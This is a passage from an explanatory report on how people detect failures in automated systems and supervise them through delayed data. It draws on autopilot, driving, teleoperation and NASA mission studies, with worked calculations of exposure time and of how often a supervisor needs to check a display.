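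Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 24 adults. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the gauges and corrected most of the faults. When it failed to correct one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. The computer corrected either 14 or nine of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block. For some participants, this number stayed the same throughout, while for the others it alternated from block to block.

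The two groups were about equally accurate in the first block. After the fourth block, the people whose computer varied in how many faults it caught were detecting more than 80 percent of the faults it missed. The detection rate stayed low among people whose computer was consistent, whether it caught 14 faults or nine. In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped correcting any faults. The consistent group then improved but did not catch up with the other group.

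This was surprising, because a computer that misses seven faults out of 16 does not deserve much trust. Parasuraman and colleagues interpreted the result as complacency. They thought that people form an opinion of a machine early and stop questioning it if nothing changes. But they measured missed faults rather than how often people looked at the gauges, so Merritt and colleagues' objection about circularity applies here.

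People may also detect fewer automation failures when the automation is more reliable, as they did in work by Parasuraman and other colleagues that Gawron summarises. In another of their experiments, participants detected 70 percent of engine faults when they did the monitoring themselves, but less than 40 percent when they supervised an automated monitor. Pilots detected more faults with the automated monitor than other participants did, but still fewer than 60 percent.

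Even in the most reliable condition of the 1992 experiment, the automation failed twice every ten minutes, which would be intolerable in most real systems. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore gave each participant only one automation failure in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). Participants who also had to steer and manage fuel were worse at detecting that failure than at detecting engine faults when the monitoring was not automated, so poor monitoring of automation does not depend on repeated failures.

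People who lose track of the automation can also be slower to take over once they know it has failed, which adds to the time they took to notice the failure. When an expert system doing a navigation task failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions. People who had kept more control over the task lost less situation awareness.

### Long watches

Time on watch also affects detection. In Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, people doing all three flight tasks and people doing a simple visual watching task were more likely to catch the single failure if it came in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than if it came in the last ten. People who only had to monitor the engine in the flight simulation did equally well early and late. This decline over time, called a vigilance decrement, is therefore common but not inevitable, and a simpler job does not necessarily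 prevent it.

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee and colleagues had participants sit in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for road hazards that the automation might not handle. Participants detected fewer hazards as the drive went on and took longer to react to the ones they did detect, a pattern called a vigilance decrement. They also found the task demanding and stressful. The experiment tested how well drivers keep watching the road, not how soon they notice that the car itself is steering badly.

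### Silent steering failures

In earlier laboratory studies, drivers responded within about one to two seconds when a car obviously and urgently needed steering, according to *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020). Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues studied what happens when the failure is milder.

In their simulator, an automated car followed a bend until its steering developed a constant error and it began to drift towards the edge of the lane. No alarm sounded. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. The researchers described each failure by how long the car would take to leave the lane if the driver did nothing, and calculated the time left when the driver took over:

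time left at takeover = time from failure to lane edge − response time

If a failure would take the car out of its lane in 4.7 seconds and the driver takes over after 2 seconds, 2.7 seconds remain. The researchers preferred to measure this remaining time because a two-second response can be early enough for a slow drift but too late for a sharp one.

Drivers took longer to respond to milder failures, and their response times varied more. One explanation is that people gather evidence of an error over time and act once they have enough. A large error provides enough evidence almost at once, while a small one is at first hard to tell from normal movement. This would also explain why pilots took longer to notice slow changes than fast ones.

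A mild failure therefore does not give the driver as much extra time as it seems. Mole and colleagues also gave some drivers a second task, listening for certain letters, and this mental load changed how quickly and how consistently they responded. From the results they built a statistical model that includes the differences between drivers and the variation in each driver's own responses. It predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. A model based only on the average driver would miss many of these outcomes, because the danger comes mainly from slow responses.

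The drivers had an advantage they would not have on the road, because each trial lasted only 15 seconds and included a steering error, although some errors were negligible. They did not take over in about 14 percent of the analysed trials. Not all of these were missed failures, since a car with a mild steering error could still be in its lane when the trial ended.

### Times and miss rates by type of failure

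Except where noted, the table gives times for people watching automation without a special warning. Means and medians are only roughly comparable, because a few very slow responses can raise the mean considerably.

| Type of failure | Response time in seconds | Misses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car suddenly steers wrongly | About 1–2 | No rate given | Earlier work described by Mole and colleagues |
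| Aircraft rolls at 12–15 degrees a second | Median 3.1 to first response | No rate given | Beringer and Harris |
| Trim runs nose-down, with a warning tone for half the pilots | Median 6.1 to first action | No rate given, but 13 of 24 failed to recover | Beringer and Harris |
| Autopilot slowly moves the controls | Mean 7.15 | 2 of 72 within 30 seconds | Vreuls and colleagues |
| Nose drifts down at 0.2 degrees a second | Median 12.5 to first response | No rate given | Beringer and Harris |
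| Autopilot stops correcting | Mean 15.68 | 21 of 72 within 30 seconds | Vreuls and colleagues |
| Engine gradually loses power | Mean 20.4 | 0 of 20 | Van den Eijkel and colleagues |
| Attitude indicator drifts and misleads the autopilot | Median 34.8 to recognising the general problem | No rate given | Beringer and Harris |
| Ice builds up while the autopilot compensates | Mean 77.7 | 0 of 20, but 8 noticed only at the stall | Van den Eijkel and colleagues |
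| Cursor responds differently to its controls | No figure given | About 31 percent within 6 seconds | Wickens and Kessel |

The remotely driven car's video delay of 193 milliseconds is short compared with every time in the table, while the pit's two-minute delay is longer than all of them. Making failures easier to see is therefore probably the better first step for getting the remote driver to respond sooner, but at the pit a faster link could save more time.

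These figures are a rough guide to which failures are hard to notice, but they aren't suitable for a safety calculation for a different system. Nearly all the participants were pilots, students or drivers in a simulator, and most of them faced a failure every few minutes or seconds. Supervisors who may go months without one are likely to be slower and to miss more. The averages also hide the slowest responses, which matter more than the median for a safeguard that has to work almost every time. The median pilot disconnected the autopilot 3.1 seconds after the fast roll began, but one took 42.8 seconds.

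The type of display also limits how widely these figures apply. Participants watched their instruments change continuously, and some could also feel the controls move. A supervisor who receives one reading every five minutes cannot watch a drift develop. A failure that a pilot would notice in 12 seconds may appear to the supervisor as a single, slightly odd number, and the supervisor cannot tell whether it is the start of a trend until the next reading arrives.

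## What late information does to a supervisor's judgement

A supervisor can study a late display closely and still misjudge the situation, because the readings don't mean what they would on a live display. This can happen in four ways, all of which are possible at the pit with its two-minute delay.

### Misreading a late display

One mistake is to take the past state for the present one. Suppose the pit has room for 10,000 litres of extra water and the supervisor hasn't yet ordered the standby pump. At 10:04 the display shows 4,800 litres, so the pit looks about half full. At 40 litres a second, the other 5,200 litres of room would last 130 seconds, which seems just long enough to restart the motor and see whether the flow returns. But the pit actually holds 9,600 litres of extra water and will overflow in ten seconds. When the level rises steadily, the correction is:

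time left = time that appears to be left − data age

Supervisors who remember the delay have to predict the present state, and their errors grow with the age of the data. Making no prediction at all gives an error of roughly:

error = rate of change × data age

If water flows into the pit at 40 litres a second and the reading is two minutes old, a supervisor who treats the reading as current underestimates the volume by 4,800 litres. Supervisors who predict the current volume can still get the rate wrong. If rain has raised the inflow to 50 litres a second and the supervisor assumes 40, the estimate is 1,200 litres too low. With data ten minutes old, the same wrong assumption would make it 6,000 litres too low.

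A changing rate makes prediction even harder. Suppose the inflow grows by 5 litres a second every minute, and the supervisor assumes that it has stayed at the last displayed value. The error grows with the square of the data's age, so the estimate is 600 litres too low with two-minute-old data and 2,400 litres too low with four-minute-old data. Such errors matter more for choosing a response than for noticing a failure, because the supervisor can notice a failure without a forecast, by comparing an old reading with what the system should have been doing at that time.

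Supervisors can also mistake a new fault for the effect of an earlier order. On another day, the inflow drops and at 11:00 the supervisor orders the pump slowed from 40 litres a second to 30. But at 10:59 debris partly blocked the intake and cut the flow to 30. The display shows the lower flow at 11:01, and the supervisor assumes the order has worked. The order cannot affect the display before 11:02, so something else must have reduced the flow.

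The supervisor could work this out from the times, but only by remembering when the order went out. *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* explains that when feedback is late, people have to recall which earlier situations and actions may have produced the result they now see. This gets harder as they give more orders. At the pit, someone who gives an order every 30 seconds always has about four orders whose effects have yet to appear.

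Finally, normal readings can reassure the supervisor after a failure has begun. On the morning the coupling breaks, the supervisor checks the display carefully at 10:01 and sees normal flow and a normal level. These readings show the site as it was at 9:59, but the supervisor logs it as healthy and leaves for ten minutes.

False reassurance affects detection directly. Mistaking an old level for the current one, or predicting the current one badly, is a problem of situation awareness. Blaming a fault on an earlier order is a wrong diagnosis, and it can also keep the supervisor from detecting the fault. These examples show how the mistakes arise but not how often people make them. Most of the laboratory evidence comes from people who were controlling a system through a delay rather than monitoring one.

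### Move and wait

In the 1960s, engineers wanted to operate machines on the Moon from Earth, with a round-trip delay of about 2.6 seconds. *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* (Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya, 2020) describes experiments in which Ferrell and Sheridan delayed operators' commands to a remote gripper. The operators made a move, waited to see the result, made a correction and waited again.

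*Effects of Time Delay in the Visual Feedback Loop* (Leslie, 1966) reports that Ferrell used delays of 0.3 to 3 seconds, and that eight of the nine operators independently discovered the move-and-wait strategy and used it consistently. The alternative was to keep moving slowly, which operators found more frustrating because they had to keep track of everything they had done during the last delay period.

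Waiting keeps the effects of different orders apart, so operators can work accurately despite the delay, but it takes time. In the formula that Farajiparvar and colleagues give for the completion time, the delay counts once for every move and once more at the end:

extra time = delay × (number of moves + 1)

A three-second delay therefore adds 27 seconds to the time eight moves take, and a two-minute delay would add 18 minutes.

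The strategy also depends on the task not changing during the wait. A gripper stays where it is, but a pit keeps filling and a vehicle keeps moving. Leslie reports that Adams, in 1961, had people steer a remote vehicle along a course at 2.7 feet per second. They were on target 98 percent of the time without a delay and 25 percent with a two-second delay. They often broke the smooth course into separate steps to give themselves time to wait, but the vehicle kept moving while they waited.

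### Tracking lights with delays of up to ten seconds

Leslie measured how much time people need when they can't set their own pace. Thirty-six Stanford students faced two rows of eleven lights. The upper lights came on one at a time in an unpredictable order. The students turned a knob to light the same position in the lower row, which responded only after a delay. They knew how long the delay was and practised with it first.

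Some lights stayed on much longer than others. Leslie calculated how long lights had to stay on for participants to match about 71 percent of them, a threshold he took from electronics.

| Delay (seconds) | Time the light had to stay on (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.6 |
| 2.6 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 19 |

Leslie had expected people to need one delay period plus about 0.3 seconds to react. They needed much longer: 3.6 seconds instead of 1.3 at a one-second delay, and 19 instead of 10.3 at a ten-second delay. Perhaps they often missed with the first move and had to wait again to see whether the correction had worked. For delays of a second or more, his results roughly fit this rule, with both times in seconds:

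time needed = 3.6 × delay^0.7

A delay ten times as long required only about five times as much time. Courses with more quick changes generally lowered people's scores but had little effect on this limit at the longer delays.

The late display was still useful. Five of the students tracked 70 lights repeatedly with a half-second delay and matched about 31 of them on average. When Leslie then covered the lower row, they matched only about 14, even though they had more practice.

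People may ignore late information when they have something more immediate to go by. In preliminary tests with a different knob, participants could feel which way it was pointing, and some stopped looking at the delayed lights. One participant found the lights more confusing than helpful. Leslie had to redesign the knob to make people rely on the display.

He also had to make the lights unpredictable, because people learn a regular pattern and act ahead of it, so they can follow it almost as well with a delay as without one. A delay therefore does the most harm when something unexpected happens, and failures are usually unexpected.

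### Fighting simulated fires

Leslie told his participants how long the delay was, but people in a simulated fire-fighting task had to work out more of this for themselves. The task fits Brehmer and Allard's 1991 definition of dynamic decision making, in which people make a series of connected decisions in real time about a situation that changes both by itself and because of what they do.

In the version Brehmer and Nählinder used, the participant acts as a fire chief and sees a map of a forest divided into 324 squares. A spotter plane reports fires accurately and without delay. The chief has eight fire-fighting units, which take time to travel and report back on what they are doing.

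In Brehmer's earlier experiments, participants coped with travel time by sending many units quickly, but they had considerable problems with dead time and late reports. For example, if a unit has put out its fire but the report has not arrived, the chief may leave that unit idle or send another one to help it.

The later experiments suggest that people don't calculate delays even when they can see them. Brehmer and Nählinder gave ten students some nearby fires, which one unit could put out, and some distant ones, which required four because they would spread before the units arrived. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the nearby fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. Four units should have been enough to limit a distant fire to four squares, but the students lost 5.7 on average, so they probably sent some units to the wrong places.

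The students had also moved most of their units before the fires broke out, which made it less important to judge travel times. In a second experiment, participants who could not move units in advance no longer distinguished between the two kinds of fire. Brehmer and Elg then gave 46 students 60 practice fires each, with feedback after every decision. The students still did not learn the time constants, and they tended to send more units than necessary, a rule Brehmer and Elg call "better safe than sorry".

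These later experiments tested control with visible time constants, not late reports or failure detection. Still, if people rely on a rule of thumb even when they can watch the delay, supervisors probably won't calculate a hidden one. Overreacting can be sensible when extra units or pumps cost little, but it is risky when too strong a response causes damage, and late readings make it harder to know when to stop.

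### What carries over to watching

In Leslie's experiment the upper lights came on without delay, and in the fire-fighting task the spotter plane reported fires immediately. Participants learned the results of their own actions late, but not the events they had to respond to. These experiments therefore show how delay affects control, but not how it affects the detection of failures.

The findings apply to supervisors once they intervene, because they are then controlling the system. They also apply to diagnosis, in which each test is a move followed by a wait. Supervisors who keep to move-and-wait can interpret each result correctly but may run out of time. If they hurry, they risk attributing a result to the wrong test.

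A constant delay should do less harm as long as the supervisor only watches. It shifts every reading by the same amount, so a pump that slows down over five minutes also slows down over five minutes on the display. Once the first sign appears on the display, the supervisor can in principle recognise the failure as quickly as on a live one.

A supervisor who compares readings of different ages can misdiagnose a failure. Suppose a pit's flow readings arrive after two minutes but its level readings take five. If a coupling breaks at 10:00, the displayed flow drops to zero at 10:02, while the displayed level stays normal until 10:05. For those three minutes, the readings look just as they would if the flow meter had failed, so the supervisor can see that something is wrong but has reason to blame the meter.

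An MIT experiment, McCandlish's *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967), came closer to testing how people supervise automation. Operators used a simulated pair of fingers to pick up a block and place it in a hole. They could steer the fingers themselves or start automatic routines that grasped the block, found the hole or released the block. The routines reduced the demands on the operators' perception more than they reduced the time the task took.

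Operators also tended to want a picture while a routine was running, to stay confident that it was doing what they had intended. McCandlish considered this evidence anecdotal. If it holds more widely, supervisors look at a display partly for reassurance, and a late display can give them outdated reassurance.

### NASA's habitat study

Most of the evidence on people who monitor equipment through long delays comes from human spaceflight. According to *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, by Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, mission control today has a team of 15 to 20 experts watching the data, supported by others in back rooms. During the day, more than 80 people are ready to detect problems and help solve them. On a Mars mission, their data could be up to 22 minutes old, and their advice could take just as long to arrive.

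The one-way delay in these trials therefore applies to both information and commands. A question and its answer take twice that long, even if the person at the other end replies instantly.

In *Autonomous Mission Operations*, Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues simulated such missions in May and June 2012 in a mock spacecraft habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Each of the four crews had an astronaut and three experienced trainers or flight controllers, with a team of eight flight controllers supporting them. The crews worked through a two-hour schedule that included maintenance, plant care and a habitat inspection.

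The one-way delay was 1.2 or 5 seconds, 50 seconds, or 300 seconds. The researchers left the 1.2-second and 5-second delays out of the main analysis because they could not separate the effect of these delays from differences in training. At each of the 50-second and 300-second delays, the crews did one routine run, two with a medical emergency and two with system failures.

In the runs with system failures, a water valve stuck fully open after 30 minutes, and a power converter shut down after 75 minutes while the display still showed its switch as on. The habitat's warning systems reported readings outside set limits, and the researchers had chosen failures whose causes were not obvious. The runs therefore tested diagnosis and teamwork more than detection, and Frank and colleagues report no detection times.

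The crews first did all the runs in a baseline condition modelled on the International Space Station. They talked to the ground by voice only and followed procedures in static documents. They then repeated the runs with several support tools:

- A texting program let crew and controllers reread messages instead of having to catch them as they arrived.
- An electronic procedure viewer marked the current step and also showed it to the ground, so controllers didn't have to ask how far the crew had got.
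- A diagnostic program named the parts most likely to have failed in the electrical system and recommended a procedure.

Participants rated their workload on a ten-point scale according to how much attention they could have spared for other tasks. In the baseline condition, the crews' average rating rose from 3.25 with a 50-second delay to 4.1 with a 300-second delay. With the tools, the average stayed flat or fell slightly. The workload of the four busiest controllers was higher at the longer delay and lower with the tools, but neither difference was quite statistically significant.

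Crews and controllers both found it significantly harder to coordinate with a 300-second delay than with a 50-second one, and significantly easier with the tools than without. But crews completed only about one fewer scheduled activity at the longer delay, and the tools made no clear difference to how many they completed.

The participants' comments help explain the higher workload. Crew members started other tasks during the long waits, and then had to find their place in the first task again. One crew member had to write down details after sending them, because mission control might ask for them again several minutes later. The same demands on memory make it hard to match results with earlier orders.

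With the tools, the controllers had less to ask the crew but more windows to watch. One controller said that workload was more noticeable because the procedure viewer gave them insight into the crew's progress. Giving supervisors more information can therefore increase the work of monitoring, even when it makes questions easier to answer.

One crew member using the diagnostic program had already completed the recommended procedure when mission control confirmed that it was the right one. This saved time, but if the procedure had been wrong, mission control would have been too late to prevent the mistake.

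The study probably overstates what the tools achieved. Every crew did the baseline runs first and then repeated the same combinations of delay and scenario with the tools, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Because the crews received all the tools together, it is also difficult to say which ones helped.

Frank and colleagues, however, think the study understates the effect of delay. The habitat was much simpler than a real spacecraft, and participants nearly always had attention to spare, so they could finish their tasks despite the delay by trying harder. They might not have been able to do so in a more demanding emergency.

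### Routine work and emergencies

Other NASA trials also suggest that crews can do routine work despite a long delay. *Human-in-the-Loop Operations over Time Delay*, by Rader, Reagan and colleagues, summarises several missions in NEEMO, a NASA programme in which crews live in an undersea habitat off Florida. NEEMO 14 ran half its time without a delay and half with a 20-minute delay and only two contacts a day. Across more than 340 exploration tasks, how many the crew completed and how long they took differed little between the two halves.

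At NEEMO 16, the crew could also do all their routine work with a 50-second delay, though the delay sometimes made it harder. But in two simulated emergencies, with delays of 5 and 10 minutes, communication between crew and ground broke down significantly. Rader and colleagues recommend tools to track the many disconnected messages that arrive in such emergencies.

The likely reason is that the crew can plan routine work in advance and do it without asking anyone. An emergency raises new questions, and each answer arrives after two delays, one for the question and one for the reply. By then the situation may have changed and the crew may have sent more questions. A trial that includes only routine work could therefore make a monitoring arrangement look much safer than it is.

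During NEEMO 21, in the summer of 2016, Li, Moore and colleagues simulated a spacecraft's life support system in the habitat, with a communication delay of 15 minutes each way (*A Simulation Based Investigation of High Latency Space Systems Operations*). A test conductor introduced malfunctions without telling the crew. When an alarm sounded, the crew reported it to mission control, which sent back instructions. The table gives the average time for five activities.

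| Part of the response | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Messages in transit | 36.00 |
| Crew logs the malfunction and reports it | 5.37 |
| Crew starts work after receiving instructions | 10.35 |
| Crew carries out the task | 10.41 |
| Other, including mission control's preparation of instructions | 7.22 |
| Total | 69.35 |

Each exchange of messages took 30 minutes in transit, but the average transit time per activity was 36 minutes because one of the five activities required two exchanges. Transit accounted for about half the total response time, so the crew would have needed about 33 minutes even with an instant link. The averages exclude two activities in which the crew took a very long time to start work, so a typical response could take longer than the table suggests.

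The results concern the response to a known malfunction. The alarm alerted the crew, and the person supporting them from shore was also the test conductor who had introduced the malfunction. A separate controller watching the delayed data could have seen the problem after about 15 minutes, roughly five minutes before the crew's report arrived, but the trial did not test whether a controller would have noticed it.

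The crew also depended heavily on mission control because they had minimal training on the simulated system. A trained crew could have dealt with some of the malfunctions without waiting. Li and colleagues conclude that crews on distant missions need to be able to handle critical malfunctions themselves.

### Mission controllers with a 20-minute delay

Most of these trials focused on the crew. *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance, Workload, and Stress* (Diamond, Leon and de León, 2025) studied ground controllers during a 21-day simulated mission. The controllers did routine tasks and off-nominal ones, in which something had gone wrong, both in real time and with a 20-minute one-way delay.

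| | Real time | 20-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks left incomplete | 0% | 16.7% |
| Routine tasks left incomplete | 0% | 12.5% |
| Off-nominal tasks left incomplete | 0% | 33.3% |
| Task forms with errors | 1 | 6 |
| Workload rating, routine tasks | 34.00 | 38.64 |
| Workload rating, off-nominal tasks | 52.78 | 58.72 |

With the delay, controllers left more tasks unfinished and made errors on more forms, and performance fell most on off-nominal tasks. The 33.3 percent figure may rest on very few tasks, because the three percentages for the delayed condition are consistent only if about a fifth of the tasks were off-nominal. Diamond and colleagues describe their study as exploratory, and larger studies could produce quite different figures.

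The delay raised workload ratings by about five or six points, while off-nominal tasks, in which controllers had to deal with a problem, raised them by about 19 or 20 compared with routine tasks. Controllers also reported more stress during off-nominal tasks, but the delay caused no significant change in stress. A supervisor working with delayed information may therefore feel no more stressed than usual while getting less done and making more mistakes. The study measured task performance and workload, not how quickly controllers noticed failures.

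### Where the evidence is thin

Researchers have studied some lengths of communication delay much more than others, according to the preliminary results of a 2024 systematic review by Parisi and colleagues. The team found 117 papers on the subject and kept 22, which reported 32 results. Of these, 28 involved one-way delays of 30 seconds to 22 minutes, as on a mission to Mars. Three involved delays of less than two seconds, and only one involved a delay in the range expected for NASA's new Moon missions.

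In a 2014 study of air traffic controllers and drone pilots by Vu and colleagues, the controllers found a five-second voice delay less acceptable than a one-second delay. A few seconds can therefore matter in a conversation, although the study doesn't show that controllers became worse at detecting problems.

Only four of the 22 papers studied problem-solving with a Mars-like delay, and all four used a delay of five minutes rather than the maximum of 22. The reviewers also included only studies in which two people or groups worked together. They would have left out an experiment in which one person watched a machine through a delay, so their review doesn't cover everything researchers know about remote monitoring.

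Tekip (2026), in *NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure*, reports on a later study of attention within such teams, led by Dorothy Carter at Michigan State University. Volunteers in a mock spacecraft in Houston worked with participants in Michigan who acted as mission control, with varying communication delays. The researchers then used a computer model to simulate a larger sample.

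Researchers concluded that delays disrupt "collective attention", when people from different disciplines focus on the same issue at the same time. Their evidence, which is partly simulated, links delay to team performance. For supervisors, it suggests that a delay could keep an expert who has noticed a problem from drawing others' attention to it in time. It does not show that delay makes any one person watch a display less carefully.

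### Vigilance and complacency

People might also watch a late display less carefully than a live one. This would add to the harm, because the supervisor would be slower to notice a failure even after the evidence had appeared.

None of the experiments and trials above varied the delay and measured how quickly people noticed failures once they appeared, so the idea that delay worsens vigilance or complacency is still a hypothesis. It is plausible because supervisors have less reason to check a display that is always out of date. In the habitat study, crew members also filled the waits with other tasks, and supervisors who do the same may be busy when a failure appears.

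A constant delay may not make supervisors slower to notice failures. It does not make failures rarer, lengthen the watch or make the signs of a failure smaller. Supervisors who know that they will learn of a failure late might even check more carefully. An experiment could find that the time they take to notice a failure increases, decreases or stays the same.

Complacency is particularly hard to judge because a delay also changes how often a supervisor should check. At the pit with room for only 4,000 litres, even live readings could not prevent a flood, so a supervisor who seldom checks the display isn't necessarily complacent.

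When there is room for 20,000 litres, a supervisor can prevent a flood by checking the readings, but must check more often if they are delayed. The supervisor has to send the order for the standby pump within 5 minutes and 50 seconds of the failure. With live readings, a supervisor who recognises the failure at a glance could check every five minutes and still be in time. A two-minute delay means checking at least every 3 minutes and 50 seconds, so a supervisor who still checks every five minutes is now complacent, even though their habits have not changed.

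## Calculating how long a failure runs before someone can stop it

The calculation of how often to check the pit works for any monitored system, provided it includes every delay. The delays add up to the exposure time, which runs from the start of a failure until a correction takes effect. The supervisor prevents the damage only if the exposure time is shorter than the time to harm, which is the time from the start of the failure until the damage becomes unavoidable.

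### Adding up the delays

The table gives the sum for an invented system. The site takes a reading every 60 seconds, and the supervisor looks at the display every 300 seconds.

| Part of the exposure time | Mean (seconds) | Worst case (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next sample | 30 | 60 |
| Delivery to the display | 120 | 120 |
| Wait for the supervisor's next look | 150 | 300 |
| Noticing time | 16 | 16 |
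| Decision | 60 | 60 |
| Command delay | 120 | 120 |
| Time to take effect | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 526 | 706 |

The first two rows add up to the information delay, which varies as the data age does. The noticing time is roughly the average time pilots took to notice that an autopilot had stopped correcting. Noticing and decision times also vary, so 706 seconds is the worst case only if the supervisor always takes the same time to notice and decide.

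Suppose the time to harm is 600 seconds. The mean exposure time is 74 seconds shorter, so the arrangement may look safe, but the supervisor stops about a quarter of failures too late. The fixed parts add up to 346 seconds, which leaves 254 seconds for the two waits. If the wait for a sample happens to be 30 seconds, the supervisor has to look within the next 224 seconds. With looks 300 seconds apart, the supervisor looks later than that in 76 cases out of 300, or 25 percent. Longer and shorter waits for a sample balance out, so the overall share is the same:

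share stopped too late = (300 − 254 + 30) / 300 ≈ 25%

This assumes that failures begin at random moments, that every wait between zero and its maximum is equally likely, and that the two waits are independent. A supervisor who looks exactly every 300 seconds would not quite fit the independence assumption, because five readings arrive between looks, always at the same points. The supervisor is too late for 15 percent of failures if each look comes just after a reading arrives, and for 35 percent if it comes just before. Timing the looks to follow the readings therefore helps a good deal, and the supervisor doesn't have to look more often.

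The sum also assumes that the supervisor recognises the failure at the first look. In the autopilot experiment, pilots without a warning missed 21 of 72 such failures. If the supervisor missed the same share at each look, each miss would add 300 seconds, and a single miss would make the correction too late. The share of failures stopped too late would then rise from 25 to 47 percent.

### Which delay to shorten

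The next table shows what happens when someone halves one part of the sum and leaves the rest alone.

| Part halved | Mean (seconds) | Worst case (seconds) | Stopped too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 526 | 706 | 25% |
| Time between looks | 451 | 556 | 0% |
| Delivery time | 466 | 646 | 6% |
| Command delay | 466 | 646 | 6% |
| Decision time | 496 | 676 | 15% |
| Time between samples | 511 | 676 | 20% |
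| Time to take effect | 511 | 691 | 20% |
| Noticing time | 518 | 698 | 23% |

Looking twice as often helps most and is the only single change in the table that brings the worst case below 600 seconds. It also gives a supervisor who misses the first sign a second chance. With the miss rate from the autopilot experiment, the supervisor would be too late for 19 percent of failures instead of 47 percent. A supervisor who never misses a sign could look slightly less often, since a look every 194 seconds would bring the worst case to exactly 600 seconds.

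Checking more often cannot prevent the harm when the fixed parts of the delay alone exceed the time to harm, as they do at the pit with room for only 4,000 litres. Preventing it then requires shortening those fixed parts.

Different tools shorten different parts of the total delay. Loutis and Aïmeur (2026), in *Technology-Enabled Fuel Supply Chain Resilience*, describe a database for fuel depots that is meant to shorten the information delay by sending alerts when stocks run low, and the decision by filling in replenishment orders for an operator to confirm. They point out that how current the alerts are depends on when somebody enters each delivery or withdrawal. If a clerk enters the day's deliveries in the evening, the information can be hours old even if it reaches the screen within a second of entry. Loutis and Aïmeur simulated the supply delays and had no operators try the system, so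 they have not shown how much time it would save in practice.

### How often to look

The time a failure takes to cause harm sets the longest safe gap between looks. Researchers have also tried to work out how often people need to look at an instrument to follow its normal movements, and how often they actually look.

John Senders, a pioneer of human factors research, started from the sampling theorem used in communications engineering. If a signal's bandwidth is W, meaning that it contains no fluctuations faster than W cycles per second, regular samples can reconstruct it if taken at least 2W times per second. For example, if the water level in a pit never swings faster than once every ten minutes, the supervisor should look at least every five minutes. A constant delay doesn't change this rate, because the supervisor needs as many readings to follow the delayed level as to follow the current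 one.

The rule assumes that the observer knows the bandwidth, remembers earlier readings and learns only the pointer's position from each look. An observer who can also see how fast the pointer is moving needs only half as many looks. The rule also assumes that the bandwidth stays constant, but a failure can change it. For example, a broken coupling makes the flow drop suddenly, even if the flow used to vary slowly. The sampling theorem can therefore help a supervisor follow a healthy system, but the supervisor may still notice a failure too late.

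In *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) describe how Senders tested his theory in the 1960s. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The number of looks per second at each dial closely followed its bandwidth:

looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44 × bandwidth

This is close to the predicted 2W. But when five high school students watched six dials, the relationship was much weaker:

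looks per second = 0.18 + 0.61 × bandwidth

The slowest of the six dials had a bandwidth of 0.03 cycles per second and had to be looked at once every 17 seconds, but by this formula the students looked at it every five seconds. The fastest had to be looked at about once a second, but the students looked at it only about every two seconds. Senders thought the two slow dials might have put more strain on the students' memory, leaving less attention for the fast ones. Total demand can't explain the difference, because the bandwidths add up to 1.2 cycles per second for both the four dials and the six.

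Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students and an eye tracker, using seven videos of 90 seconds each. They found almost the same relationship as Senders did, although the students had practised for only 20 seconds. The students caught only about half of the crossings, even though they had no other task and knew that pointers would cross constantly. They caught 31 percent on the slowest dial, despite looking at it more often than the theorem requires.

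The students looked at the dials at irregular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and they looked more at fast-moving pointers. They probably noticed some of this movement out of the corner of their eye. The students matched their looks to the bandwidths much better when the fast dials were in the middle than when they were at the edges, where the students had to move their eyes further.

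*On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) describes three models by Senders of how people monitor instruments. In the first, people look at regular intervals. In the second, they look at random, but more often at instruments whose readings change faster. In the third, they decide when to look again based on what they last saw. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) combines the third model with queueing theory, because a person can attend to only one instrument at a time while the others wait. In a related model by Carbonell, the observer looks next at the instrument with the highest risk, which depends on how likely it is to cross its limit unseen and how serious that would be.

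A supervisor watching a live display can sensibly look again sooner after a reading close to the limit. If the display is delayed, the supervisor has to judge how close the system may be to the limit by now, so even a reading that seems safe may call for another look as soon as the next one arrives. A number that changes once a minute also has no movement to attract attention, so the supervisor loses one of the cues that the students seem to have used.

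None of this accounts for the burden of looking. Sheridan's *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970) offers a procedure for choosing the time between looks that gives the greatest net benefit. It assumes that the supervisor resets the controls after every look, using the best information available. Before each look, the procedure estimates how much the new information is likely to improve the next setting.

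A much simpler calculation for failures shows the same trade-off. Suppose every second of exposure costs the same amount, so a look is worthwhile only because it shortens the average wait. The cheapest gap between looks is then:

gap = √(2 × cost of a look × average time between failures / cost per second of exposure)

Whether a supervisor should look more often when data arrives late depends on how the damage builds up. If a look costs 10 cents of the supervisor's time, failures come every 100 hours on average and each second of a failure costs 80 cents, the best gap between looks is 300 seconds. The information delay doesn't appear in the formula for this gap because it adds the same cost to each failure however often the supervisor looks. If instead all the damage occurs 600 seconds after the failure begins, each second of delay shortens the longest safe gap by one second.

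People don't necessarily choose the best gap between looks. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) had people predict a randomly varying signal and penalized them for every sample and every error. Participants tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when these were the best strategy. This resembles the students' frequent looks at the slowest dial, but the task tested prediction, not failure detection. The signals in both experiments moved constantly. A supervisor whose machine has run well for months may make the opposite mistake and look too rarely.

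### How much evidence to wait for

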